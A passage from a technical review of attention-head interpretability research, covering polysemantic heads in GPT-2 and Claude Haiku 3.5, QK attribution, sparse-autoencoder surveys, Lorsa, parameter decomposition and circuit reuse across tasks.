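The researchers looked at examples of these unclassified rows and saw consistent patterns missing from their list. On many of the rows, L1H4 attended from one line break with indentation to an earlier one with deeper indentation. The label "unknown" therefore doesn't mean the head was behaving randomly, but nobody measured how many of the rows this new pattern covered.

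They tested whether three of the behaviours affect the model's predictions. For each one, they wrote templates that resembled code in the training data and had an obvious next token. They then replaced L1H4's attention at a single position with attention only to the start-of-text marker, which in effect switched the head off there.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Top prediction correct, before and after | Average probability of the right token, before and after |
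|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to previous tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Switching the head off at other positions in the same prompts had little effect, so the drops probably did not come from general damage to the model. In the last test, the model usually still chose the right token, but its confidence fell by more than half.

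The classification shows that L1H4 attends in different ways on ordinary text, and the ablations show that the model depends on at least three of these behaviours. The ablations used templates, though, so they don't show how often each behaviour helps in ordinary text. The induction prompts were also quite similar, using only three different pairs of the token L1H4 attended to and the token that came next. The researchers tried to find out how one set of weights produces all three patterns but made little progress.

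### Attention in terms of features

Both studies classified attention by which token the head attended to. In larger models, knowing which token a head attends to often does little to explain why. Kamath and colleagues therefore explain attention scores in terms of the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the residual stream.

Each feature has a direction, v, and an activation, the strength with which it is present. Writing the residual stream at both positions as a sum of features and putting these sums into the attention score gives one term for every pair of features:

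$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_f\sum_g a_f\,b_g\left(v_f^\top W_{QK}\,v_g\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here a_f is the activation of feature f at the current token, and b_g is the activation of feature g at the earlier one. The expression in brackets comes from the head's weights and measures how well the two features match in its QK circuit. Listing the terms by size is called QK attribution.

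The invented head L5H3 gave "Japan" a score of 2 in the text "Japan pays in". Suppose that the position of "in" has two active features, "payment" with an activation of 2 and "preposition" with an activation of 1. "Japan" has two as well, "country" and "start of sentence", each with an activation of 1. If there is no bias or error, the score might break down like this:

| Feature at "in" | Feature at "Japan" | Product of activations | Match in the QK circuit | Contribution to the score |
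|---|---|---|---|---|
| payment | country | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| payment | start of sentence | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| preposition | country | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| preposition | start of sentence | 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Almost all of the score comes from the first pair, so L5H3 seems to attend to "Japan" because the text is about payment and "Japan" is a country.

OV attribution does the same for the head's output. It pairs a feature at the attended token with a feature that the head writes at the current one. The size of each term depends on the first feature's activation, how strongly the OV circuit converts its direction into the second feature's direction, and the attention weight. In L5H3, the largest term might pair "Japan" at the attended token with "say yen" at the current one.

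Kamath and colleagues used QK attribution on Claude Haiku 3.5 with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", which looks like ordinary induction. The attribution terms showed two searches at once, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, the model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave common names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the feature helps the model predict "Sally" on this prompt. The researchers warn that the names they give heads apply only to the prompt they studied.

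QK attribution explains the score but not the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Adding a start-of-text marker with a score of 5 to the "Japan" example would cut the weight on "Japan" from 0.665 to 0.05 without changing any row in the table. Kamath and colleagues can examine the scores at other positions by hand, but have no automatic way to find which ones matter. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could use this competition between scores to attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind when it isn't. Studying one pair of positions at a time can't reveal such a rule.

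### Induction on rhymes

Luger and colleagues built QK and OV attribution into HeadVis, their tool for browsing attention heads. It plots all the heads in a model against measures such as the induction score, shows passages where a chosen head attends most strongly, and breaks individual attention scores down into features. Their simplest case study in Claude Haiku 3.5 is of a loose form of induction.

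The head was active on a poem with lines ending in "dream" and "gleam". When the model reached "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream". The word "gleam" had not occurred before, so an induction head that matched identical tokens would have had no earlier copy to match.

In the QK circuit, the strongest pair was an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a line break after an "ee" sound. In the OV circuit, it was "the current token is a line break" and "say a line break". The head therefore copies the same way a standard induction head does and differs only in matching more loosely. It sometimes matches identical tokens too. When "I'm" occurred a second time in the same passage, the head attended from "'m" to the token after the earlier "I'm".

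Other heads matched words across languages, words with opposite meanings, "aunt" with "uncle", and the first item of one list with the first item of another. This fits the looser induction rule that Olsson and colleagues suggested, with features in place of tokens. Heads in early layers more often copied literally, and the looser forms appeared from the middle layers on.

### Three behaviours of the line width head

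Another head in Claude Haiku 3.5 already had a label from earlier work. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how the model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters it has written, although it receives only tokens. One of the heads the paper covers, in an early layer, attends from a line break to the previous one and helps compute the line's width.

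When Luger and colleagues looked at the same head on ordinary text, they saw three behaviours:

- On line breaks, it attends to an earlier line break, as the earlier work had found.
- On years, it attends from the last three digits to the first. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", for example.
- On long words that the tokenizer splits, it attends from a later piece to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret".

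The head appears to treat years and split words differently, although they could be counted as one role because both involve reading the earlier piece of something that the tokenizer has cut up. Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs on the pairs of tokens where it wrote most strongly. They ran principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, on each set and coloured the points by behaviour using simple rules about the tokens. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets.

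They call this a way to come up with hypotheses, not to test them. PCA shows the directions with the most variation, which may have no effect on the attention score. Two behaviours could look separate in a plot even if that separation doesn't affect what the head does, or they could overlap and be separate only in dimensions the plot leaves out.

The clusters and clear patterns in the tokens made Luger and colleagues fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. They report that the three behaviours cover most of the examples they looked at, but they don't give a percentage comparable to the one for L10H7. A stronger test would be to build three heads, one for each behaviour, and check that together they reproduce the original.

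Even the behaviour with the simplest description had an unexpected limit. QK attributions on years paired "the current token is 1" with a feature for the last three digits, which suggested that the head worked for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues changed the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown. Each attribution explains only one score, so a researcher still has to try many inputs to find where a rule stops applying.

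### The answer selection head

The "answer selection" head in Claude Haiku 3.5 was harder to describe. Using QK attribution, Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attend to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. Part of the attention score came from an interaction between a "correct answer" feature at the option and a feature at the last token indicating that the model was about to answer. Another part didn't depend on the question format, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers elsewhere too. The researchers also moved the "correct answer" feature from the right option to a wrong one to confirm that it affected the model's choice.

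On ordinary text, none of the passages where the head was most active were multiple-choice questions. This is not surprising, because such questions are rare in training data. The attention patterns were hard to interpret, which Luger and colleagues say is typical of heads in the middle layers. PCA gave one continuous cloud for the queries, the keys and the outputs, so it showed no sign of separate behaviours but couldn't rule them out.

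Feature attributions showed a clearer pattern. In every passage, the OV circuit copied content from the attended token. The QK circuit matched content the model had marked as relevant with a position where the model was about to produce such content. In a multiple-choice question, the relevant content was the correct option. Luger and colleagues saw the same kind of match in a sentiment-labelling task and in a dialogue between two speakers.

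However, the features were completely different in each case. To test whether the head treats them alike, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that then pointed in a similar direction. The closest ones also marked relevant content, though not mainly in multiple-choice questions. These features point in nearly unrelated directions in the residual stream, so the head's weights bring them together. The same happened with the queries. For the line width head, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

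This is decent evidence for one broad role, and Luger and colleagues guess that the head is monosemantic. They are unsure because they checked only a handful of examples and can't state the role precisely enough to test it. "Content that the model has marked as relevant" could describe very different passages. With a more precise description, they could go through every example and count the exceptions.

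### A head that finds the odd one out

The last head described in *HeadVis* is in a middle layer and attends mostly between places, people and teams. Luger and colleagues noticed that it attended from "Knicks" to the basketball player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. They guessed that the head avoids pairs that belong together and wrote sentences to test this. At "Madrid", it attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, but not to Modrić, who did. They call this role same-set suppression.

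A larger test used 185 sentences that each named five cities and claimed they were all in one country, although one wasn't. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. Picking a city at random would give 20%.

To see how this works, Luger and colleagues compared the head's query for each country with its key for each city, after subtracting the average query over all countries and the average key over all cities. They used cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions to 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. The similarity averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and 0.01 between a country and cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a slightly positive similarity, 0.17, so the head's query and key weights reverse the relationship.

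The head's pattern was much less clear in ordinary text. Some passages where the head was active didn't mention places, and others mentioned only places from the same region, with no odd one out. In one passage, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, which the tokens alone don't explain.

In the QK attribution for this attention, the strongest pair was a feature for Ivory Coast at "Ivory" and a feature for Zambia at "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia and had mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. An earlier head had attended from "a" to that name and written information about Zambia into the residual stream at "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it fell to 0.10.

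Across the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27, higher than for Zambia but well below the 0.87 for Ivory Coast. Same-set suppression predicts low attention to Zambia, but it doesn't explain why Ivory Coast got so much more than most other countries. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places, and that this part can't be cleanly separated from the rest. The name also describes only the head's attention, not what the head writes.

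### Why L10H7 was easier to describe

L10H7 is in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 small, and most of its effect goes straight to the logits. McDougall and colleagues could therefore describe its output in terms of vocabulary tokens, and much of what it looks for in terms of the model's current predictions. Because the vocabulary is a complete list, they could check their description against every token. There is no similar list for what early heads write to later layers, so researchers have to use autoencoder features, which depend on the autoencoder's training and leave part of the activations unexplained.

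A precise rule also made the ablation possible. A computer can check, at every position in OpenWebText, whether the attended token was one of the model's likely next tokens and remove everything else. A similar test for the answer selection head would need a rule for what counts as relevant content, and nobody has written one. For the line width head, a test that kept only its responses to years, split words and line breaks would be feasible because a computer can recognise all three, though the rule for years would have to include the limit at 1986.

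Model size also matters, since researchers couldn't work out the query side of L10H7 even in GPT-2 small, which is far smaller than Claude Haiku 3.5. They didn't find an equally clean head in larger models. Such heads could be rare, or copy suppression in larger models could depend on information that the unembedding vectors don't capture.

None of these heads came from a random sample. L10H7 had already stood out on IOI sentences, researchers noticed L1H4 because it behaved in two ways on one prompt, and *HeadVis* examined heads that were extreme on some measure or already had a label. The case studies show that some heads have one role and others have several, but they can't show how common either kind is.

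## Surveying heads through learned features and smaller units

Finding out how common single-role heads are requires examining every head in a model in the same way. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) described each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small by the features it writes, and estimated that about 90% of them have at least two unrelated roles. Other researchers have stopped treating the head as the basic unit and rebuilt attention layers out of smaller parts, many of which draw on several heads.

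### Crediting features to heads

Kissane and colleagues work with a vector they call z, the weighted average of values that a head holds before it applies its output matrix. In GPT-2 small, z has 64 numbers. Each layer has 12 heads, so the layer's z vectors, laid end to end, make one vector of 768 numbers. Kissane and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder per layer to rewrite that long vector as a sum of features:

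$$z = \sum_m f_m\, d_m + b + \varepsilon$$

Here d_m is the direction of feature m and f_m is its activation, which is zero for almost every feature at any one token. The vector b is the same for all tokens, and ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture.

Because z lists the heads in a fixed order, each direction d_m splits into 12 slices of 64 numbers, one for each head. The credit that head k gets for feature m is the length of its slice as a share of all the slice lengths:

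$$h_{m,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{m,k}\rVert}{\sum_{j}\lVert d_{m,j}\rVert}$$

In an invented layer with three heads of two numbers each, a feature has the direction (0.48, 0.64, 0.6, 0, 0, 0). The heads' slices of this direction have lengths 0.8, 0.6 and 0, so the heads get 57%, 43% and 0% of the credit. An autoencoder trained on the layer's final output couldn't give this breakdown, because the layer has already added the heads' contributions together by then. An autoencoder trained on a single head couldn't find a feature that two heads write jointly.

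The credit comes from the autoencoder's weights and doesn't depend on any text. Kissane and colleagues can also calculate how much each head and each earlier token added to a feature's activation on a particular text.

The autoencoders reproduce the layers reasonably well. On average, 3 to 21 features are active at a token, depending on the layer. When an autoencoder's output replaces the real one, the model keeps 76% to 99% of the benefit it gets from that attention layer, measured against setting the layer's output to zero. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that some would consider this baseline too harsh, and a harsh baseline makes the scores look better.

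Two of them also rated 30 random features in each layer, and found a clear explanation for 80% on average. The lowest share was 60%, in layer 8, though with only 30 features the true figure there could be from about 41% to 77%.

Some features are very narrow. One, in a smaller two-layer model, is active when "board" came right after an earlier occurrence of the current token, so it predicts "board" by induction. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of such features, each for a different next token. An induction head can therefore have many features that all belong to one role, and someone has to judge which features to group together.

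### Ten features for each head

For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, Robert Krzyzanowski took the ten features with the highest credit and judged whether they were conceptually related.

| Judgement of the ten features | Heads | Share of the 144 |
|---|---|---|
| All related (plausibly one role) | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related apart from one or two | 8 | 5.6% |
| Clearly in two groups | 4 | 2.8% |
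| Anything else | 118 | 81.9% |

The 90% estimate counts every head outside the top row. Without the eight heads that have only minor exceptions, the estimate falls to 85%.

The 14 candidates include L4H11, the previous-token head from the IOI circuit, and L9H9, one of the circuit's name movers. L8H1 was new, and its ten features all involve copying a preposition, such as "with" or "from", that occurred earlier in the text. But some heads in the IOI circuit had no features that fit their IOI labels, perhaps because IOI is a small part of what they do.

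L9H9 also shows that being one of the 14 heads proves little. Its ten features all involve copying, usually of names, but Elhelo and Geva found many other relations in its weights.

### How far to trust the 90%

Kissane and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because one unrelated feature is enough to refute a single role, while ten related features are only weak evidence for one. This reasoning holds if every judgement of "unrelated" was correct, but a head with a single role could fail the test because a related feature was misjudged.

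Some of the autoencoder's features may mean nothing, and about 20% of those in the random samples had no clear explanation. If every head had one role, these unclear features were the only exceptions, and the ten features for each head were independent draws, about 11% of heads would have ten related features, 57% would have one or two exceptions and 32% would have more. Krzyzanowski's top row is almost exactly what this noise would produce, so 14 could be a serious undercount of the single-role heads. But noise would leave only about 46 heads with three or more exceptions or a clear split in two, and he found 122. Most heads in GPT-2 small therefore seem to write several kinds of feature, though the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as "about 90%".

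The grouping may also be too narrow. All ten features of L5H10 track the subject of the text and raise the logits of words that suit it. Krzyzanowski counted the head as polysemantic because some of the subjects were unrelated, though Kissane and colleagues say one could also call it a general "context" head with a single role. The same question arises for the invented L5H3, with its capitals and currencies. Only one person judged the heads, so we don't know how often a second person would have drawn the same groups.

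The method has other weaknesses that make it miss real roles. Most of the autoencoders have 24,576 features, or about 2,000 per head, and Krzyzanowski looked at ten of each head's. If a second role accounted for a tenth of a head's features, ten random picks would miss it 35% of the time.

The ten features weren't chosen at random, either. The credit score favours features that a head writes almost alone, so it misses any role that several heads share. It also ignores how often a feature is active. A head could therefore count as polysemantic because of two features that are rarely active, whereas studies like that of L10H7 weight each behaviour by its effect on real text. Kissane and colleagues suspect that their autoencoders for the late layers lack features for the negative name movers, including L10H7, so a survey of features may miss some of what these heads do.

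### Checks without the autoencoders

Kissane and colleagues directly tested one head that had been judged polysemantic, L10H2. Two kinds of feature stood out. Some copy a digit from earlier in the text, as when "Image 2/8" makes a later "Image 5/" likely to continue with "8". Others predict the random-looking characters in a web address, such as those after "pic.twitter.com/". They generated a set of prompts for each behaviour and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. In both sets, removing L10H2 raised the prediction error more than removing any other head in the layer.

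So L10H2 matters for two tasks with little in common, which is good evidence against a narrow label such as "digit copying head". But it is one head out of 130. The ablations also can't rule out a broader description that covers both tasks, because they measure only how much worse the predictions get.

The features also distinguished the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, L5H1 and L5H5. Many of L5H1's features were active only when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage.

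Suppose a text contains "green tea leaves". If "green tea" appears later, two tokens match, but if "black tea" appears, only "tea" does. Simple induction would predict "leaves" in both cases. Kissane and colleagues generated random sequences with matches of different lengths and measured how much attention each head gave to the token that induction would predict. L5H5 gave it about 0.7 even when a single token matched. L5H1 gave it less than 0.3 for one matching token and more than 0.7 for longer matches.

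They then took real passages with a long match and replaced the earlier of the last two matching tokens, like changing "green tea" to "black tea". L5H1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5 still scored 0.43. On a random sample of text, L5H1's strong attention was again mostly on long matches and L5H5's mostly on matches of one token.

This is better evidence than the survey because it doesn't rely on autoencoders or on anyone's judgment of what is related. It also shows a limit of the usual induction test, which repeats a random block of tokens. Nearly every token in the second copy comes after a long stretch that matches the first copy, so L5H1 and L5H5 both look like ordinary induction heads.

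### What the induction heads tell S-inhibition heads

Wang and colleagues did not determine what the induction heads write in the IOI task to mark the position of the repeated name. Kissane and colleagues removed the layer 5 autoencoder's features one at a time at the second mention of the subject and found that three mattered. All three were active on repeated tokens, and each depended on whether the token's earlier copy came just before or just after "and". In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the signal would be that the first "John" came after "and".

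They also checked this without the features. They ran IOI sentences with different names and extra filler text, which changed both the absolute positions and the distance between the two mentions. They put the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 from those sentences into the original run, and the model kept 93% of its logit difference, relative to deleting those outputs. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 44%. Other replacements, such as "plus" or a comma, left between 29% and 68%. The word "and" carries much of the signal, but some of it survives every replacement they tried.

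The same features show that the label "S-inhibition head" is partly wrong for L8H6. Kissane and colleagues followed one route, from layer 5 through L8H6 to the queries of L9H9, and looked at how it changes L9H9's attention to the second name in the sentence. The route lowers that attention if the name is the subject, as the label implies, but raises it if the name is the indirect object, which is the right answer.

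Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in these attention scores. This kind of analysis works only where the autoencoders work, and the ones for layer 0 and layers 7 to 11 have noticeable errors on IOI sentences.

### Features that draw on several heads

An attention-output autoencoder can show that two heads share a feature, but a researcher has to trace case by case which earlier tokens the feature comes from. In *Progress on Attention*, a research update from Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe a multitoken transcoder, which learns the features and their source tokens together. They ask readers to treat the results like something a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

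Each feature in the transcoder has an encoder, which computes an activation s_j from the residual stream at each token, and a decoder direction, which the feature writes at the current token. In between is a "head loading vector", with one number l_k for each head in the layer. These numbers mix the real attention patterns into a pattern for the feature:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i}\left(\sum_k l_k\, A^{k}_{ij}\right) s_j$$

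Suppose a "country" feature has an activation of 3 at "Japan" and zero elsewhere. Its loadings are 0.8 on L5H3 and 0.5 on L5H6, an invented head in the same layer. At "in", L5H3 puts 0.665 of its attention on "Japan" and L5H6 puts 0.2. Both heads move the feature, so its weight on "Japan" is 0.8 × 0.665 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.632, and it arrives at "in" with an activation of about 1.9.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on single layers of an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attends to anything that breaks a pattern, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. The induction features relied mainly on heads already known for induction and often had nearly identical head loadings. At least for induction, the label "induction head" still fits these heads, although they share the role as a group.

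Jermyn and colleagues tested whether operations span heads by training a second version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error, and its features attended more often between tokens with no apparent connection. They treat this as moderate evidence that features spread over heads. A feature that can mix every pattern in a layer has more freedom than one tied to a single head, so it should fit a little better even if operations don't span heads, but a factor of two to four is large.

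They also trained autoencoders on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10. A joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as two separate ones to reach the same error. They took this as evidence that attention features span layers. The saving could also arise if heads in both layers read much the same information from a token, even without working together.

These comparisons all measure how well the transcoder reproduces activations, not how well the model predicts text with the transcoder in place. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why a head attends where it does. For the line width and answer selection heads, that was the part that took the most work to explain.

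Jermyn and colleagues tried to break attention scores into features that pair a query with a key. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, however many other features they added, and it still didn't match the real attention patterns well. Some of the induction features were quite specific, such as induction on surnames or on syllables that start with "C" or "K".

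### Thousands of narrow heads

Jermyn and colleagues first tried to replace an attention layer with a much wider one, but gave up because it was too hard to train. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) got a version of this idea to work in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Their replacement, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), learns its own attention patterns as well as what information to move.

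A Lorsa unit works like an attention head, except that its OV circuit has one input direction, w_V, and one output direction, w_O. Its activation at token i is a single number, and it writes that number times w_O:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_V \cdot x_j)$$

He and colleagues trained Lorsa to predict the output of every attention layer in two models. At each token, only the Lorsa units with the largest activations contribute to the prediction.

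| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Units active at each token | 64 | 128 |

The Lorsa units in Pythia-160M include narrow versions of roles previously assigned to whole heads. One does induction only for the word "you", another predicts acronyms, and a third predicts the next number in a sequence. In the larger Pythia 1.4B, Gould and colleagues had found both succession and acronyms in one head, L12H0. Lorsa gives each behaviour its own unit, which makes labels easier to assign, but each layer then needs thousands of them.

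He and colleagues studied how units in Llama-3.1 8B fetch the numbers in sums like "36+62=". Three units attend to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

GPT-4o wrote descriptions of Lorsa units and of features from autoencoders of the same size, then used the descriptions to predict activations. Lorsa scored higher in 6 of the 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. Lorsa units are therefore about as easy to describe as autoencoder features.

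He and colleagues also measured how many original heads are needed to supply 90% of each unit's output in Pythia-160M. About half of the units need only one head, a quarter need two, and the remaining quarter need three or more. The "you" unit splits almost equally between L5H0 and L5H7, which both do induction. In the main text, they report that only about 25% of units span several heads, which conflicts with this count unless the 25% covers only units that need three or more.

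Lorsa reconstructs a layer's output less accurately than an autoencoder does, but the autoencoder has a partly unfair advantage because it takes that output as its input. In one comparison, Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in a layer's output unexplained. When He and colleagues fixed the QK circuits to those of the original heads, the unexplained share rose to 12.4%. They conclude that Lorsa learns something the original QK circuits lack.

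But the difference is small, and in the fixed version every unit uses the attention pattern of a single original head. That seems at odds with Jermyn and colleagues' finding that features tied to single heads needed many more active features to reach the same error. Both results can be right, because a small change in error can correspond to a large change in the number of active features.

The units share QK circuits in groups of 64 or 128, so many of them attend in exactly the same way and are not independent parts. Most units are also never active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found that starting each group of units inside the directions one original head uses sharply reduced the number of inactive units and improved the reconstruction. This initialization might also change the count of units that span several heads, because every unit then begins in one.

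Krzyzanowski's survey of GPT-2 small found that most heads had more than one kind of feature. That is a problem for labeling heads, but a different one from failing to interpret them. He et al. cite the survey as an example of failed attempts to interpret over 90% of the heads.

### Splitting the weights themselves

The transcoders and Lorsa are new networks that imitate an attention layer. Bushnaq and colleagues instead divide up the model's own weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, or subcomponents:

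$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, V_c, and writes one direction, U_c. A second network predicts which subcomponents the model needs at each token. The training loss penalises predicting that many are needed, and also penalises any change in the model's output when the others are partly or wholly removed. Some of these removals are random, and a search chooses others to change the output as much as possible.

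Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and six heads per layer. They found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which the model needs around 205 at any one token.

The query weights of all six heads in a layer form one matrix, so a subcomponent can span heads. Its U_c splits into one slice per head, much like the feature directions of Kissane and colleagues, and the length of a slice shows how much of the subcomponent is in that head. In layer 1, most query and key subcomponents have some weight in every head, and none belongs entirely to one. Bushnaq and colleagues call this only weak evidence that the heads compute things jointly. A long slice doesn't show that the head uses it, and training favors a small number of pieces, which can lead the method to merge weights from different heads that read the same direction.

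They therefore looked at what particular subcomponents do. L1H1 looks like a standard previous-token head, with about 60% of its attention on the previous token. The model needs one particular query subcomponent and one particular key subcomponent at nearly every token. In several heads, this pair interacts most strongly when the two tokens are close together. Removing that query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them heavily, while removing any other query subcomponent made no noticeable difference. This is much stronger evidence for a shared operation than the slice lengths are.

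The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and similar tokens to draw attention back to the last boundary in the text. L1H4 attends to boundaries far back and L1H5 to boundaries a few tokens back. L1H1 also contributes, so "previous-token head" describes most of its attention but leaves out this second operation. L1H1 shares both operations with its neighbours.

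Another query subcomponent is less spread out, with most of its weight in L1H3, a smaller part in L1H5 and almost none elsewhere. It is active on forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and with two key subcomponents it makes the verb attend to an earlier "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is". A label for L1H3 based on this behaviour would be fairly accurate, if limited. The detector is crude, though, and often links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

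Bushnaq and colleagues avoid the term "attention head superposition" for such sharing, because an operation can span several heads even if the layer has no more operations than heads.

The reliability of these findings depends on how well the subcomponents approximate the model. The table gives the prediction error with different subcomponents switched on. The last column shows the point in the original model's training when it had the same error.

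| Subcomponents switched on | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| The needed ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Those with any predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Those with a predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

All the pieces together perform close to the original model. The small sets of pieces that make the method useful for explanation perform much worse, leaving the model about as good as it was a tenth of the way through training. Even so, Bushnaq and colleagues point out that other researchers reported the same figure, 10%, for GPT-4 after replacing just one layer with an autoencoder.

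The adversarial test is less reassuring. Even the most damaging removals it finds should have little effect, because the search may touch only pieces that the model supposedly doesn't need. After 20 steps of search, the divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25, and the output no longer resembled the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't survive every such attack. Still, the result means that "unneeded at this token" is an approximation, and so is any list of the subcomponents, and therefore the heads, behind a given prediction.

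## The same heads compared across tasks and prompts

A head that matters for two tasks, as L10H2 in GPT-2 small does, may still have only one role. Every study that measures the same heads on several tasks has this problem. Suppose that ablating L5H3 ruins a model's answers to both "Japan pays in" and "The capital of Japan is". There are three ways to explain this:

- L5H3 does the same thing both times. It attends to "Japan" and writes a set of associations that includes "yen" and "Tokyo".
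- L5H3 does something different in each task, depending on the rest of the text.
- L5H3 gives general support. Later layers may need some part of its output that is the same in every text, so removing the head damages every task.

The ablation results would look the same whether a head performs one operation in both tasks, performs a different operation in each, or provides general support. Replacing the head's output with its average can help identify general support, because the average preserves whatever is the same in every text. To tell one operation from two, researchers have to compare what the head attends to and what it writes in each task. If one description fits both tasks, the model is reusing the head in the same role.

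### Names and colours in GPT-2 medium

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick compared IOI with the Colored Objects task. Each Colored Objects prompt gives one worked example, then describes three objects on a table, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always answers with one of the three colours but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On IOI, it always gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

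Merullo and colleagues traced both tasks with path patching and found similar steps.

| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeat | Duplicate-token and induction heads mark the repeated name | Largely the same heads mark the repeated object, "pencil" |
| Direct the mover heads | Inhibition heads (L12H3, L13H4, L13H13) signal which name to ignore | Content gatherers (L11H6, L11H7, L12H15) signal which object the question is about |
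| Copy the answer | Mover heads, including L15H14 and L16H15, copy a name | Mostly the same mover heads copy a colour |
| Lower a wrong answer | The negative mover L19H1 lowers the repeated name | L19H1 is almost inactive |

They took the most important 2% of heads at each step of the tracing, which gave 32 heads in at least one of the two circuits and 25 in both, an overlap of 78%. Two random sets of the same sizes from the model's 384 heads would share about two. By contrast, an earlier study of how GPT-2 small handles a "greater than" task found a circuit that shares essentially no heads with the IOI circuit.

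The evidence that the tasks reuse the mover heads goes beyond the count, because the heads perform the same operation in both. They attend to the candidate answers in the text and raise the logit of the one they attend to most, which amounts to copying one option from a list.

The inhibition heads are outside the Colored Objects circuit but still active. They attend to the colour words and write against them, as they do with names in IOI. But they spread their attention over all three colours and the answer to the worked example, so their signal doesn't help the mover heads select the right colour. The heads therefore do much the same thing in both tasks, but to the wrong targets here. This similarity could be missed from the patching result alone, a 1% to 3% improvement in logit difference. L19H1 puts most of its attention on the first token, so it is effectively inactive.

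Merullo and colleagues tested this interpretation by forcing the three inhibition heads and L19H1 to split their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the model made no new mistakes.

The accuracy figure is less informative than it looks because the researchers used the right answers to decide where the heads should attend. L19H1 lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours was bound to raise accuracy, and changing only this head gave 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, which is more interesting because they act mostly through the mover heads. The mover heads' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. This is what we would expect from the IOI circuit, and it is good evidence that inhibition heads affect mover heads in the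 same way for names and colours.

The researchers chose these two tasks because both involve picking one option from the prompt, so neither could easily have revealed a second role. For example, a prompt about names or colours would not reveal the mapping from a year to the next year that Elhelo and Geva found in many of this model's name-copying heads.

### Three classes of effect

Tracing a circuit by hand for every task is slow. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, describe a method that scores every head in a model at once and needs no prompt templates. They multiply the output of each head by a gate, a number between 0 (head off) and 1 (head unchanged). The gates form a matrix G with one row per layer and one column per head. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only the gates to minimise

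$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G)\; -\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

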